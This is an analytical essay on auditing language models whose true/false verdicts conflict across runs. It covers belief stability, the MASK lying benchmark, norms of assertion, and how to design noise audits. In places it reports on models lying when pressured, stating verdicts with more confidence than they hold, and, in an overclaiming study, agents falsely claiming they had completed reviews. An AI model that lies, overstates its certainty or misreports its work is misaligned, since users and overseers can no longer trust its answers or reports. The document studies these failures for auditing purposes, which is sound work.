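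To see whether stability affects behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stabilities. They asked each model whether the statements were true, then objected three times and recorded how far its support for its first answer moved each time. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The evidence for individual combinations was weaker. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference included zero in 24 of them, and in one it lay entirely in the opposite direction. Dies and colleagues also caution that the probe's values are estimates of credence, not direct observations, and the stability scores depend considerably on the method used to estimate the conditional probabilities.

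Graded stability thus measures something different from repeated sampling. A model could call a claim true in all of a hundred runs and still abandon it at the first objection. It could also hold to a false claim against any evidence, so a stable belief is not necessarily reliable. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 21 models, put statements about invented places, drugs or words in front of true ones. The models often withdrew more than half of the true statements they had accepted.

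### Inconsistent answers as no belief

The broadest sceptical argument is that a language model only predicts text and so cannot believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth in many areas because it helped them reproduce. A model may likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text. The reply shows that models could have beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no representation that meets their requirements for belief.

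A narrower form of scepticism seems more useful for conflicting verdicts: the model may have beliefs about many things but none about this claim. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) allows for this possibility in a test of lying. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a factual proposition with a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it, for example by asking for a misleading press statement. To count as a lie, a statement must differ from what the model believes, so the benchmark has to establish that belief separately.

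Ren and colleagues determine what a model believes by asking it about a proposition three times without any pressure. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions about related details. Another language model then identifies the position each response takes. They treat the shared position as the model's belief if the responses agree, and record "no belief" if the responses conflict or show a lack of knowledge. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often.

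The procedure reduces the risk of mistaking a guess for a belief, but three answers are a small sample. If a model answers "true" with probability 0.9, three runs will conflict 27 percent of the time, and the test will record no belief despite the strong leaning. If the probability is 0.6, the three runs will agree 28 percent of the time, and in almost a quarter of those cases all three answers will be "false". The indirect questions will filter out some of these accidental agreements, but they will also exclude more of the steady leanings. These errors probably matter little for well-known facts, on which most models rarely change their answers.

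The no-belief category also affects the score. Ren and colleagues do not count an example as a lie if the model has no belief, but they keep it in the total. Suppose a model lies on 30 of 100 examples and has no consistent belief on another 20. Their method gives a score of 30 percent, but the model lies on 37.5 percent of the 80 examples where it has a belief. Both figures are useful for comparing a steady model with an erratic one. Neither shows whether the inconsistency is itself a kind of dishonesty.

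### Choosing a notion for the purpose

No single notion serves every purpose, and most audits need only one or two of them.

| Purpose | Suitable notion | What to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a complaint about one reply | The answer just given | The whole conversation, with the reasoning trace if there is one |
| Measuring how often users get conflicting answers | The verdict probability, without calling it a credence | Repeated runs |
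| Publishing one verdict per claim | The most frequent answer | Enough runs to establish the majority, and its size |
| Predicting how the model will act on a claim | A hidden credence | Stated probabilities from several runs, and other kinds of prompt for a weaker model |
| Predicting whether the model will give way to objections | Graded stability | Probe readings, checked against actual objections |
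| Monitoring a model for deception when its answers may be untrustworthy | An internal state | A probe tested for accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use |
| Deciding whether a statement was a lie | A belief that holds across related questions, or else no belief | Repeated neutral questions, direct and indirect |

The last three rows leave an outside auditor at a disadvantage. Probes require access to the model's activations, which customers of a hosted service do not have, and an auditor testing for lying needs some assurance that the neutral answers are honest.

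If a claim has a verdict probability of 0.6, it makes sense to ask the model for a probability in a fresh set of runs. If the stated probabilities cluster around 0.6, the model seems consistently unsure, and it is fair to say that it thinks the claim slightly more likely true than false. If they cluster around 0.9, the model may call a claim true only when it is very confident, and rewording the verdict question may remove much of the conflict. If they fall into two groups, one near 0.9 and one near 0.2, the runs are probably reaching different conclusions as they reason. The auditor should then report the two groups, because an average of 0.6 would describe none of the runs.

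## Deciding whether the inconsistency is a failure

Two people who find that a chatbot gave them opposite answers might complain that it is unreliable, that it treated them unequally, or that it was dishonest. These complaints need different evidence, and the conflicting answers provide only some of it. Sometimes neither person has grounds for complaint, because they were really asking about different things.

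### Unreliability

If a model calls a claim true in a fraction p of its answers and false in the rest, its error rate is 1 − p if the claim is true and p if it is false. An auditor who doesn't know whether the claim is true can still conclude that the error rate is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p. With p = 0.6, at least 40 percent of the answers are wrong.

A similar bound holds for a whole set of claims. Whenever two runs return "true" and "false" on the same claim, exactly one of them is wrong, so the average error rate is at least half the average disagreement rate. Suppose an audit covers 200 claims. The model never varies on 150 of them, and on each of the other 50 it gives one verdict in 80 percent of runs and the opposite verdict in 20 percent. The disagreement rate is 0.32 on those 50 claims and 0.08 overall, so at least 4 percent of all answers are wrong. Working claim by claim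 gives a slightly better bound of 0.2 × 50/200 = 5 percent. Only opposite verdicts count towards these bounds. If a model answers "true" in 50 percent of runs, "false" in 20 percent and "uncertain" in 30 percent, the auditor can only be sure that at least 20 percent of the answers are wrong.

Inconsistent answers about a clear claim prove that some are wrong, but the bound gives only the minimum error rate. Consistent answers can also be wrong. The bound is zero for the business hypotheses on which ChatGPT was wrong ten times out of ten.

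Users who receive a correct verdict at p = 0.6 have also lost something, because they have probably received a lucky guess rather than knowledge. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the view that a sentence can pass on knowledge as long as some state of information reliably causes it, whatever the speaker's attitudes. At p = 0.6, nothing reliably causes the sentence "this is true". *Defining Knowledge* (2024), which adapts philosophers' definitions of knowledge to language models, includes one on which knowledge is simply true belief. Even that definition excludes a lucky guess, because a guess is not a belief.

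### Unequal treatment

If 1,000 people ask a model about a true claim and it answers correctly with probability p = 0.6, about 600 get the right answer and about 400 get the wrong one. Nothing about the people or their questions explains who gets which answer. Each person sees only one answer and cannot tell from it what the others saw.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks for the same reasoning and standards in similar situations. In its example, a proof of the Pythagorean theorem submitted under two students' names should get the same mark both times. OpenAI also says that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question.

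Neither passage quite covers random variation, which gives everyone the same chance of a wrong answer. People often accept a lottery as fair when there isn't enough of something for everyone, but correct answers are not scarce, so that defence doesn't apply here. Equality is still a poor goal by itself, because equal treatment can make things worse for many users and better for none. If p = 0.4 on a true claim, a server that always returns the more probable verdict gives all 1,000 people the wrong answer, whereas sampling would have given about 400 of them the right one. When the inequality comes from chance alone, it seems best to treat it as one of the harms of unreliability.

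Variation is a different problem when the model's verdict depends on who is asking. Suppose half of the users ask about a true claim in English, with p = 0.95, and half in Persian, with p = 0.25. Overall p is 0.60 and the disagreement rate is 0.48, the same as if p were 0.60 for every user. But Persian speakers get the wrong answer 75 percent of the time and English speakers 5 percent of the time. An auditor will miss this difference unless they compare p between the groups.

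### Lying and the norms of assertion

Conflicting answers do not show that the model lied, because it may have formed a different belief in each run or had no belief at all. Showing that it lied requires a test like that of Ren and colleagues, which compares a model's answers with and without pressure.

Honest speech requires more than not lying, however, and philosophers have tried to say what. A useful starting point is a remark such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it". Nothing prevents both halves from being true, and yet it is absurd to assert them together. The puzzle is known as Moore's paradox. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, give the usual explanation, which is that anyone who asserts something vouches for believing it. Other philosophers think assertion requires more than belief, or something else entirely. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting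 with Bots*, list four rival rules, and they treat a pair of flat, opposite verdicts quite differently:

| Assert a claim only if | Two runs that flatly give opposite verdicts |
|---|---|
| it is true | One of them breaks the rule |
| you know it | Both probably do, because the correct one was lucky |
| you have good reason to believe it | Both do, unless the runs found different evidence |
| you believe it | Perhaps neither does, if each run formed its own belief |

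So the belief rule is the only one that could easily excuse both answers, and language models seem to apply it to speakers. Zheng and colleagues asked twelve models which sentences a speaker could say, given what she believed and what her evidence showed. If her evidence supported a claim she disbelieved, the models had her deny it. But the models did not use the same rule when inferring a speaker's beliefs from her words, and their reasoning traces suggest they were recalling facts about the paradox. The study is therefore weak evidence that any rule governs the models' own assertions.

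In another test, the models' acceptance of half of the paradoxical sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on, and by 40 points without, when the speaker was reading it from a worksheet. The same words can be an assertion in one setting but not in another. This matters to auditors because a model can't hedge if the prompt permits only the words "true" and "false", so a bare "true" is weak evidence about its honesty. OpenAI's Spec includes a case in which a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate. The model can acceptably say that it is flipping an imaginary coin and then give the result. This misleads nobody because the model has disclosed that its answer is random.

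Some philosophers deny that chatbots assert anything. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sorts theories of assertion by whether they define it through norms, effects, causes or commitments, and whether chatbots make assertions depends partly on the theory. On a commitment theory, a speaker who asserts something is expected to defend it, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported. Williams and Bayne think that advanced chatbots do all this impressively well, though imperfectly. They also take seriously the objection that a chatbot loses nothing when it loses credibility, and they settle on an intermediate category, "proto-assertion". They reject the idea that a chatbot speaks as somebody's proxy, in part because it is often unclear whose. This seems less of a problem when a company publishes a model's verdicts under its own name. An auditor can leave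 the matter open and ask what a reasonable user would take the answer to mean.

### Bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes a bullshitter as someone who does not care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Bullshit seems a better description than lying for a program that answers yes to one person and no to the next.

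One can test part of the charge of indifference by checking whether the model's verdicts depend on the truth. If it answers "true" with probability p = 0.6 both for a set of true claims and for comparable false ones, its verdicts don't help distinguish them, as one would expect from indifference. If p is 0.6 for the true claims but 0.1 for the false ones, the model still often contradicts itself, but its verdicts do track the truth. With equal numbers of true and false claims, a verdict of "true" is right 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 86 percent of the time. The models that corrected themselves after Full Fact published an article were also responding to evidence, whatever their other faults.

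I think Frankfurt's idea applies better to tone. A model can track the truth fairly well and still sound equally sure of every answer, whether or not it would give the same one on another run.

### What a flat answer conveys

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) bases a standard of honesty on this point. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. The paper calls the match between how certain an answer sounds and how rarely the model contradicts it "faithful uncertainty". By this standard, a flat "true" at p = 0.6 misleads the user even if the claim is true. A flat "true" at p = 0.99 on a false claim is what the paper calls an honest mistake.

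I think this is the best version of the dishonesty charge, because it doesn't require a hidden belief or a motive. One objection is that a model may have no access to what it would write in other runs, and it is odd to call someone dishonest about a fact they cannot know. Yona and colleagues reply that the model's weights determine its confidence, so a model could in principle learn to report it, although they agree that current models do this badly. For an audit, I would use "honesty failure" to mean that the answer conveys more certainty than the model has, without implying intent. A developer who has seen the verdicts flip in testing and still displays them without qualification is harder to excuse, because the developer knows they are unstable.

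A stable verdict is also not enough, since a model with a sharp threshold can output "yes" in almost every run when its credence in the claim is only 0.60. An unhedged "true" from this model would be faithful as Yona and colleagues define the term, but would badly overstate its credence.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Spec tells models to be forthright about their confidence and not to mislead users by making intentionally untrue statements or deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding. As a rule of thumb, a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and more so when the stakes are high. It should normally use ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and give percentages only on request. So at p = 0.6, "I think this is true" would be acceptable, but "true" without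 a qualifier generally would not. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly states that Claude should not convey beliefs with more or less confidence than it has.

The Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A confident answer could be either the best outcome or the worst, so the ranking does not settle when to hedge. Suppose that dropping the hedge gains one unit of value if the answer is right and loses c units if it is wrong. If the answer has probability r of being right, hedging is better when c is greater than r / (1 − r). At r = 0.6, the loss must be more than 1.5 times the gain for hedging to be better. At r = 0.95, it must be more than 19 times the gain, which might be true for a question about drug doses but probably not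 for one in a pub quiz.

These documents state aims. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI described the Spec as partly a target and said it wasn't claiming that its models already follow it perfectly. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Spec and found compliance of 72 percent for GPT-4o and 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, with later models in between. They caution against taking the absolute figures too seriously. They graded one sampled response to each prompt, so the test can't show whether a model that complied once would comply again. The Spec's wording also changes, so an auditor should cite the version in force when the answers were given. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update that added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

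### The case for variability

Joshi and colleagues would object to much of this section's framing. They see a language model as a probability distribution over answers, and the variation as information about that distribution. A server that always returns the most probable answer discards that information. If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.51, the server returns "true" every time, and users who compare answers will never discover how close the decision was.

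I think tests should sample a model's answer many times. Suppose a model endorses a dangerous medical claim in 2 percent of runs. A test that uses one deterministic answer will probably miss this, while 100 sampled runs have an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of showing it at least once.

Their evidence that determinism makes models less capable is weaker. They tested 17 models, many of them now old, on four standard language tasks and on reworded versions of those tasks, then measured how much of the original accuracy the models kept after the rewording. For Claude the figure was 0.85 to 0.91 with sampling and 0.79 to 0.82 without. However, the sampling condition took a majority vote over ten answers, while the deterministic condition used only one. Voting can raise accuracy by itself. If each answer is right with probability 0.6, a vote over ten is right about 73 percent of the time, counting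 ties as half. A user who gets only one sampled answer doesn't get this benefit.

The argument that variation reveals uncertainty has the same problem, because only someone who sees several answers can see the variation. A person who asks once and is told "true" cannot tell whether the model gives that answer 60% of the time or every time. So the argument supports sampling repeatedly and telling users the result, rather than giving each user a single sampled answer.

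Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stability, which helps in deciding what a user is owed:

- Bitwise determinism means that the same prompt always produces exactly the same text.
- Distributional reproducibility means that individual answers may differ but their frequencies stay the same, for example that p is 0.6 on every server and every day.
- Semantic stability means that the meaning or outcome stays the same when someone repeats the question or changes it slightly.

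Bitwise determinism, distributional reproducibility and semantic stability don't quite run from strictest to weakest, although they have been presented that way. A model with p = 0.6 everywhere for a claim has perfect distributional reproducibility but no semantic stability on that claim. Bitwise determinism doesn't guarantee semantic stability either, because a small change of wording can still reverse the verdict.

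Few users need identical text, since two differently worded explanations of why a claim is false serve them equally well. Auditors and regulators need distributional reproducibility, meaning that the proportion of each answer stays the same when the test is repeated. Otherwise the rate they measured in March may not apply in April. On a clear factual claim, I think users should get semantic stability, meaning answers that agree even if the wording varies, or a warning that the answer might have been different where the model can't provide that. Semantic stability isn't enough on its own, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

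### When different answers are proper

Opposite verdicts can both be correct when the claim is ambiguous. "Georgia borders the Black Sea" is true of the country and false of the American state. In such cases, OpenAI's Spec allows a model to ask a clarifying question, or to guess and state its assumption. The wording matters because, as Yona and colleagues point out, models can be uncertain for different reasons. "It depends which Georgia you mean" shows the user that the claim is ambiguous, whereas "I'm not sure" could also mean that the model doesn't know the answer.

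New evidence can also justify a change. Grok's replies about the airport video should have changed once a correction was attached to the post. In the Spec's example, about the population of Paraguay, the good answer comes from a web search and includes a date, so an older figure and a newer one don't contradict each other.

The correct answer can also depend on where the user is. Drivers in Los Angeles may turn right at a red light after stopping, unless a sign forbids it, but drivers in New York City may do so only where a sign allows it. A model that has its users' locations should give different answers in the two cities. Without a location, it should answer that the rule varies.

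Under the Spec, models should present relevant context and perspectives on contested questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a stance. Two answers may therefore properly differ in emphasis, and the error bound does not apply if there is no fact for the verdicts to get wrong. But a flat "yes" to one user and a flat "no" to another would still present an open question as settled. Some scientific questions, by contrast, have a factual answer that nobody yet knows. If two verdicts disagree on whether there are living microbes under the surface of Mars, one of them is wrong, but no auditor can say which, so the right verdict for now is "uncertain".

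An auditor can check whether one of these excuses applies by adding the missing condition to the claim and running it again. Suppose "Georgia borders the Black Sea" has p = 0.7. If "the country of Georgia" gives p = 1 and "the US state of Georgia" gives p = 0, ambiguity explains the whole conflict. If the country version still gives p = 0.8, ambiguity explains at most part of the conflict.

### Classifying a conflict

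I suggest taking the questions in this order:

1. Do the answers give opposite verdicts? If they differ only in wording, there is no failure. If one is "true" and the other "uncertain", neither need be wrong, so go to question 4.
2. Could both be right, given a difference in meaning, date, place or evidence? Write the condition into the claim and repeat the runs. If the conflict disappears, go to question 4.
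3. Does the claim, with its conditions fixed, have a true-or-false answer? If so, the smaller of p and 1 − p is the minimum error rate. It is a reliability failure if this exceeds a limit chosen beforehand for the use in question. If the question is one of values, there is no reliability failure.
4. Did the answers convey more certainty than the model had, or leave out an assumption on which the verdict depended? If so, it is an honesty failure. If the required format ruled out hedging, the failure lies with whoever chose the format.
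5. Does the model consistently give the opposite verdict when asked neutrally? If so, the answer may have been a lie, and the auditor should look for whatever pressure or instruction produced it.

Conflicting answers can be a failure of reliability, honesty, both or neither. If p differs between groups of users, the auditor should report that difference too.

Grok gave conflicting replies about the account named Daily Iran Military. One called it the official account of Iran's military and another said that it was not. The question has a factual answer, and it is hard to think of a reading on which both replies are right, so one was wrong. Two replies are too few to estimate a rate, particularly as the users' wording differed. If an auditor fixed the wording and got 35 "official" and 15 "not official" replies in 50 runs, the estimated minimum error rate would be 30 percent, far above a limit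 of, say, 5 percent, even allowing for chance. The quoted words contain no hedge. If the full replies were also unhedged, the conflict is a failure of both reliability and honesty, though nothing suggests that Grok lied.

Now suppose a driving app's assistant is asked whether drivers may turn right at a red light, and it says "true" in 70 of 100 runs and "false" in 30. When the auditor adds the location to the question, the assistant says "true" in all 100 runs for Los Angeles, but for New York City it says "false" in 80 and "true" in 20. The assistant is right to answer differently for the two cities, but the conflict among its New York answers is a failure, because at least 20 percent of them are wrong and a driver may act on them. If all the New York answers were hedged, with wording like "I think so, but check the local rules" or "I don't think so, but check", this is only a reliability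 failure. If they were stated without a hedge, it is also an honesty failure.

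## Designing a noise audit of a model's verdicts

Judging a conflict between two answers usually requires an estimate of the verdict probability p, and a reliable estimate requires a planned series of runs, called a noise audit. Noise audits began as studies of human experts, and most of the design carries over to language models.

### The insurance study

In 2015 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues asked 48 underwriters at a large insurance company to set premiums for the same risks, based on realistic summaries. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent. In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise,'* Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) report that the typical difference was 55 percent of the pair's average premium. If the average was $11,000, a 10 percent difference would mean premiums of $10,450 and $11,550, while a 55 percent difference would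 mean about $8,000 and $14,000.

The company's claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by a median of 43 percent on identical claims, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the three researchers' book *Noise*. The executives had guessed 10 percent, which was also the median answer when the researchers asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much expert judgments vary.

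Kahneman said in an interview with Frueh (2022), *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, that the company had been completely unaware of its problem. The gap between the expected and the actual scatter made the result hard to dismiss. An auditor of a model can copy this part of the study with little effort by asking the people responsible for the product to write down, before the first run, the disagreement rate they expect and the highest rate they would accept. Without that record, they can easily decide afterwards that whatever rate came out is normal.

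In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Olivier Sibony describes a noise audit as giving many people the same problem and measuring how much their answers differ. An investment firm that tried this on its analysts found an average difference of 44 percent between any two valuations of the same company. The judgments have to be independent. Sibony points out that if the boss gives an estimate first, everyone else's estimates will move towards it and the noise will seem to vanish. In an audit of a model, no run can have access to an earlier answer.

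Kahneman and Sibony said that algorithms have no noise, because the same problem always gets the same answer. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, objects that their claim is true of programs with fixed rules but overlooks how machine learning differs. The objection has since become much stronger, because chatbots can give opposite answers to the same question.

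The insurance study compared different people, whereas repeated runs compare a model with itself. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, mentions a closer parallel. Software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, and their two estimates differed by 71 percent on average. Such studies are awkward to run with people, who may recognise the case and repeat their first answer, but a model in a fresh session has no memory of the case.

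### Measuring scatter without the answers

An auditor can measure noise on claims whose truth nobody knows. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at a shooting target from behind. The holes show how widely the shots scattered, but not how far they landed from the bull's-eye.

The same point follows from the arithmetic. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) gives the general rule that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. In the earlier formula for true-or-false claims, the noise term is p(1 − p), which does not depend on whether the claim is true.

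Noise is defined as *unwanted* variation, however, so measuring it requires judging which variation is unwanted. In the law review article, the question is why lenient judges, rather than average ones, should count as noisy. The judgment is easier for factual claims, because two opposite verdicts can't both be right once the claim has a fixed meaning, date and place. The auditor should therefore specify all three in each claim before the first run.

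### Choosing the claims

The underwriters priced the kind of risk they saw at work, and the claims in an audit should likewise come from real use. Good sources are user logs (with personal details removed), public threads in which people ask a chatbot to check something, and requests sent to fact-checkers. Claims that the model itself writes are a poor substitute. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, had five models write true and false statements about 1,000 films and then judge the statements. GPT-5 agreed with the labels on 98.9 percent of its own statements but only 84.8 percent of Claude's. Some of the gap may come from wrong labels, since nobody checked most of them. Even so, a model will probably look more consistent on claims it wrote itself.

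A random sample of claims from real use may contain few hard ones. The auditor can fix this by stratifying the sample, which means dividing the claims by topic and difficulty and drawing a set number from each group. The overall disagreement rate must then weight each group by its share of real use. Suppose hard claims make up 20 percent of use but half of the sample, and the disagreement rate is 0.30 on hard claims and 0.04 on easy ones. The unweighted average is 0.17, but the rate in real use is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.092.

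Auditors should rate a claim's difficulty by signs that don't depend on the model's answers, such as how recent the claim is, whether a standard reference work settles it directly, and how long a human checker needs. If they rate claims as "hard" because the model gave inconsistent answers in a trial, the audit will show that hard claims are noisy for any model.

Some of the claims should have known answers, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict in all three runs on every claim when it had detailed instructions, but it called fewer than half of the claims incorrect, although all of them were false. If a set has only false claims, a program that answers "incorrect" to everything gets a perfect score. Pairing each true claim with a similar false one avoids this.

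It also helps to include a few claims that no current model should get wrong, such as "Paris is the capital of France". If the verdicts on these vary, the fault is probably in the audit's own software.

### Testing the product that people use

A developer interface, or API, lets a program send thousands of questions cheaply. But its answers may differ from those users get, because a consumer product adds its own hidden instructions, search tools and choice of model. Google and OpenAI raised this objection to Full Fact's tests. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* avoided the problem for the eight proprietary models it tested by running each one in its maker's command-line program.

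If testing every claim in the product costs too much, the auditor can run the full set through the API and a subset of perhaps 40 claims through both. If p is similar in both for these claims, the API results are a reasonable stand-in for the product's. If it differs, the results describe only the API, and the auditor should state this in the audit's title.

The company that hosts an open model also affects its verdicts. In the overclaiming study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reviewed files containing planted defects through two hosting companies. It missed 61 percent of the defects through one and 42 percent through the other. An audit that lets a routing service choose the host will mix results from different hosts.

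Each run needs a new session, with stored memories and personalisation switched off. Some services cache answers and return the stored copy when the same question comes in again, so ten runs may produce ten copies of one answer. Long, identical answers that arrive unusually fast suggest this is happening. If the auditor can switch this kind of cache off, the runs will show the model's own variation. If real users receive stored answers, a second set of runs with the cache on will show what they experience. Another kind of cache stores only the intermediate calculations for the start of a prompt. It is much less of a concern because it doesn't fix the answer.

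For every run, the log should contain:

- the exact prompt, its language, the time, and the account and location settings
- the product version, the model identifier, any system fingerprint and the host
- the temperature and other settings, where the auditor can see them
- the full answer, any visible reasoning trace, and a saved copy of each page the model retrieved

An audit needs a saved copy of each retrieved page as well as the link, because the page may change. It also needs a record of the model's settings. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) sets out a protocol for repeated questions about brands and re-analyses earlier studies. For one of these studies, one manuscript gives the temperature as 0.3 and another as 0.7. The data files don't record the temperature, so nobody can now tell which is right.

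### Varying the conditions on purpose

Repeating one exact prompt measures only part of the variation that users encounter, because they phrase the question differently, ask on different days and write in different languages. An auditor should vary these conditions and record them for each run, so that the analysis can separate their effects.

Rewordings should leave the question unchanged. "Is it true that X?" and "Can you check whether X?" are fair variants. "X, right?" pressures the model, so it tests something else. Loaded questions can have a large effect. When Dutta and colleagues asked models about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each of 1,000 films, GPT-5 confirmed that the scene existed in 46 percent of them, while the researchers estimate that about 12 percent have such a reference. Loaded questions are worth testing because people ask them, but the results belong in a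 separate table.

A model's verdict can depend as much on the instructions as on the question. In *Beyond Verdicts*, GPT-5 read the full text of each study before judging a false claim about it. It called 33 percent of the claims incorrect with a short prompt and 75 percent with detailed fact-checking instructions. An auditor who writes a careful prompt may therefore measure much better fact-checking than the public gets.

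If the prompt lists possible answers, their order should alternate between "true or false" and "false or true", in case the model favours whichever comes first. For claims translated into other languages, a second translator should translate them back to check that the meaning hasn't changed, since a change in meaning could explain a different verdict. The audit should also put the claims in random order and spread runs over several days and times of day, because ten runs sent within one minute share the same web pages and much the same server load.

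Testing every combination of 200 claims, three wordings, two orders of the options, two languages and five days, with five runs of each, takes 60,000 queries. A smaller audit can run all 200 claims ten times in one standard wording, which takes 2,000 queries. It can then test 40 of those claims in three wordings and two languages on two days, with five runs of each combination and the order of options chosen at random. This adds 2,400 queries.

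### Fixing the verdict categories

Some answers fall between the categories true, false, uncertain and declined, and the rule for those can change the result more than the model does. Suppose ten runs on one claim give four answers of "true", three of "probably true", two of "the evidence is unclear" and one of "false". The share of the 45 pairs of runs that conflict depends on what the auditor does with "probably true":

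| "Probably true" counts as | Pairs with any difference in verdict | Pairs with opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| true | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| uncertain | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Someone who chose the rule after seeing the answers could report anything from 9 to 64 percent. The auditor should write the rule down beforehand, with examples, and report both columns. The auditor should also record each answer's direction and hedging separately, so that "probably true" becomes "true, hedged" and the hedge can still be used to judge whether the answer conveyed too much certainty.

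An audit also needs a rule for handling refusals and failures. *Beyond Verdicts* puts missing, malformed and refused outputs into one category, "No Response". For a noise audit it is better to separate them, because the user receives a refusal as an answer, while a dropped connection is little evidence about the model. The overclaiming study handled failures well. When eight runs of its open models produced no review, the researchers reran each one under the same conditions and reported that including the reruns changed no overall result by more than half a percentage point.

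Leaving out awkward answers is riskier. Dutta and colleagues always offered the models "I don't know" and excluded those answers when calculating accuracy, though they found that including them did not change the ranking of the models. In a noise audit, excluding them would make a claim with six answers of "true" and four of "I don't know" look perfectly consistent, when 24 of the 45 pairs of answers disagree, a rate of 0.53.

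### How many runs

Suppose first that the auditor only wants to know whether the model ever contradicts itself on a claim. With two possible verdicts, the chance of seeing both in K runs is

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

The two subtracted terms are the chance that every run returns "true" and the chance that every run returns "false". The auditor estimates p as the share of runs that return "true". The standard error of this estimate, its typical distance from the real p, is the square root of p(1 − p)/K.

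| Runs (K) | Chance of seeing both verdicts, p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | Standard error, p = 0.6 | Standard error, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 5% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 20 | over 99% | 88% | 18% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 50 | over 99% | 99% | 39% | 0.07 | 0.04 |

If a model gives its more common answer with probability p = 0.9, five runs will miss the inconsistency more often than not. A 95 percent chance of detecting it takes 29 runs, or 299 if p = 0.99. Halving the standard error of the estimate of p takes four times as many runs.

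When all the runs agree, the standard error formula gives zero, which wrongly implies that the estimate of p is certain. The Wilson interval, which the overclaiming study uses for its 20 runs per condition, avoids this. If 20 out of 20 runs return "true", the estimate of p is 1 and the 95 percent interval is 0.84 to 1. For 9 out of 10, the interval is 0.60 to 0.98, so ten runs can't distinguish a model that rarely changes its verdict from one that often does.

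An auditor who wants the average disagreement rate over many claims should divide the queries differently, using more claims and fewer runs of each, because claims differ so much from one another. If three quarters of all claims never vary and the rest have p = 0.8, the average disagreement rate is 0.08. With 2,000 queries, the standard error of that average is 0.009 for 1,000 claims run twice, 0.011 for 200 claims run ten times, and 0.023 for 40 claims run fifty times. Running 200 claims ten times each is a good compromise, since it loses little precision and gives some idea of which claims are unstable.

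Żatuchin, whose company sells a product based on the protocol, offers a rule for setting the number of runs from a pilot:

runs = 4 × (variance between repeated answers) / (variance between questions)

With this many runs, 80 percent of the variation in the questions' averages reflects real differences between the questions. In a study of 250 questions about brands, the two variances were 0.080 and 0.414. The rule gives 0.77, so one run was enough. For five versions of a single question about gifts, there was too little data to set a number of runs. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs for all audits, but Żatuchin withdrew them.

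The rule can mislead in a noise audit because it tests whether the runs distinguish the questions from one another. A model that firmly accepts half of the claims and firmly rejects most of the others will pass with a single run, which can't show any variation. The rule is useful for ranking claims by p, but the table above is the better guide for measuring how much the verdicts on each claim vary.

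Comparing two conditions on one claim, such as two wordings, takes more runs than people often expect. In Żatuchin's simulations of the number of brands in an answer, five runs per condition detected a large difference only 15 to 19 percent of the time, and detecting it 80 percent of the time took 15 to 25 runs. For verdicts, a difference of the same size would be between p = 0.90 and p = 0.43.

An audit can save money by running every claim five times and then studying only the claims that received both verdicts, as long as the final estimates use only new runs. Suppose there are 200 claims, all with p = 0.9 and therefore a disagreement rate of 0.18. About 82 of them will receive both verdicts in the first five runs, and their average disagreement rate in those runs will be 0.44. These claims differ from the rest only by chance, so their rate in new runs would be around 0.18.

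### The grader's own noise

When there are thousands of answers, another language model, called the grader, usually turns each one into a verdict. The grader's verdicts can vary too. A noise audit of the grader simply gives it the same answers several times and checks whether its verdicts change.

The overclaiming study included an audit of this kind, in which each of 774 agent reports was classified eight times. All eight classifications agreed for 91.1 percent of the reports, and a single classification matched the most common one 97.7 percent of the time. For the other 69 reports, an average of about two of the eight classifications differed from the most common one. In 43 of these, the disagreement was mainly over whether the agent had falsely claimed a complete review or had only failed to mention the gap. The study's main result counts both as misleading, so these disagreements hardly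 affect it. The researchers also recalculated the main percentages thousands of times, each time using one randomly chosen classification per report. The average for each percentage was within one point of the published figure.

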